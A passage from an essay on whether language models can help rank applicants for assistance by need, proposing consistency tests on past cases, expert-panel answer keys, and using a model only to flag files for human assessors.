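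If the form is scored by arithmetic, an ordinary program should do it, since it will give the same result every time. A model is more useful when a rule contains a phrase such as "significant pain or distress", which no formula can interpret. The clinic results suggest that clear instructions can improve such work a great deal, but the instructions have to state the principle as well as the procedure. Otherwise the model may favour the household most likely to succeed when the law gives priority to the most vulnerable. Before using the model, the institution could run it on a few hundred past cases, then change the name, the order of the applicants, or the cause of the need and run it again. If a result changes and the rule doesn't justify the change, the model isn't following the rule.

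The case for letting a model judge need itself is still weak. None of these studies compares a model's ranking of real applicants with an independent measure of the harm each would suffer without help. The newer models did well in the simulated clinic, where the researchers had decided in advance which patients were urgent, but there is no such answer key for real applicants. A panel of experienced assessors could produce something close to an answer key by judging a few hundred cases without seeing the model's answers.

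Until somebody does this, a model could help by reading each file after the rule has scored it and flagging cases that look wrong. If Vera's form shows that she can wash, dress and cook, but her daughter mentions the smell of gas in a letter, the model can ask an assessor to look again. A mistaken flag would waste some of the assessor's time, but it wouldn't move anyone down the list.
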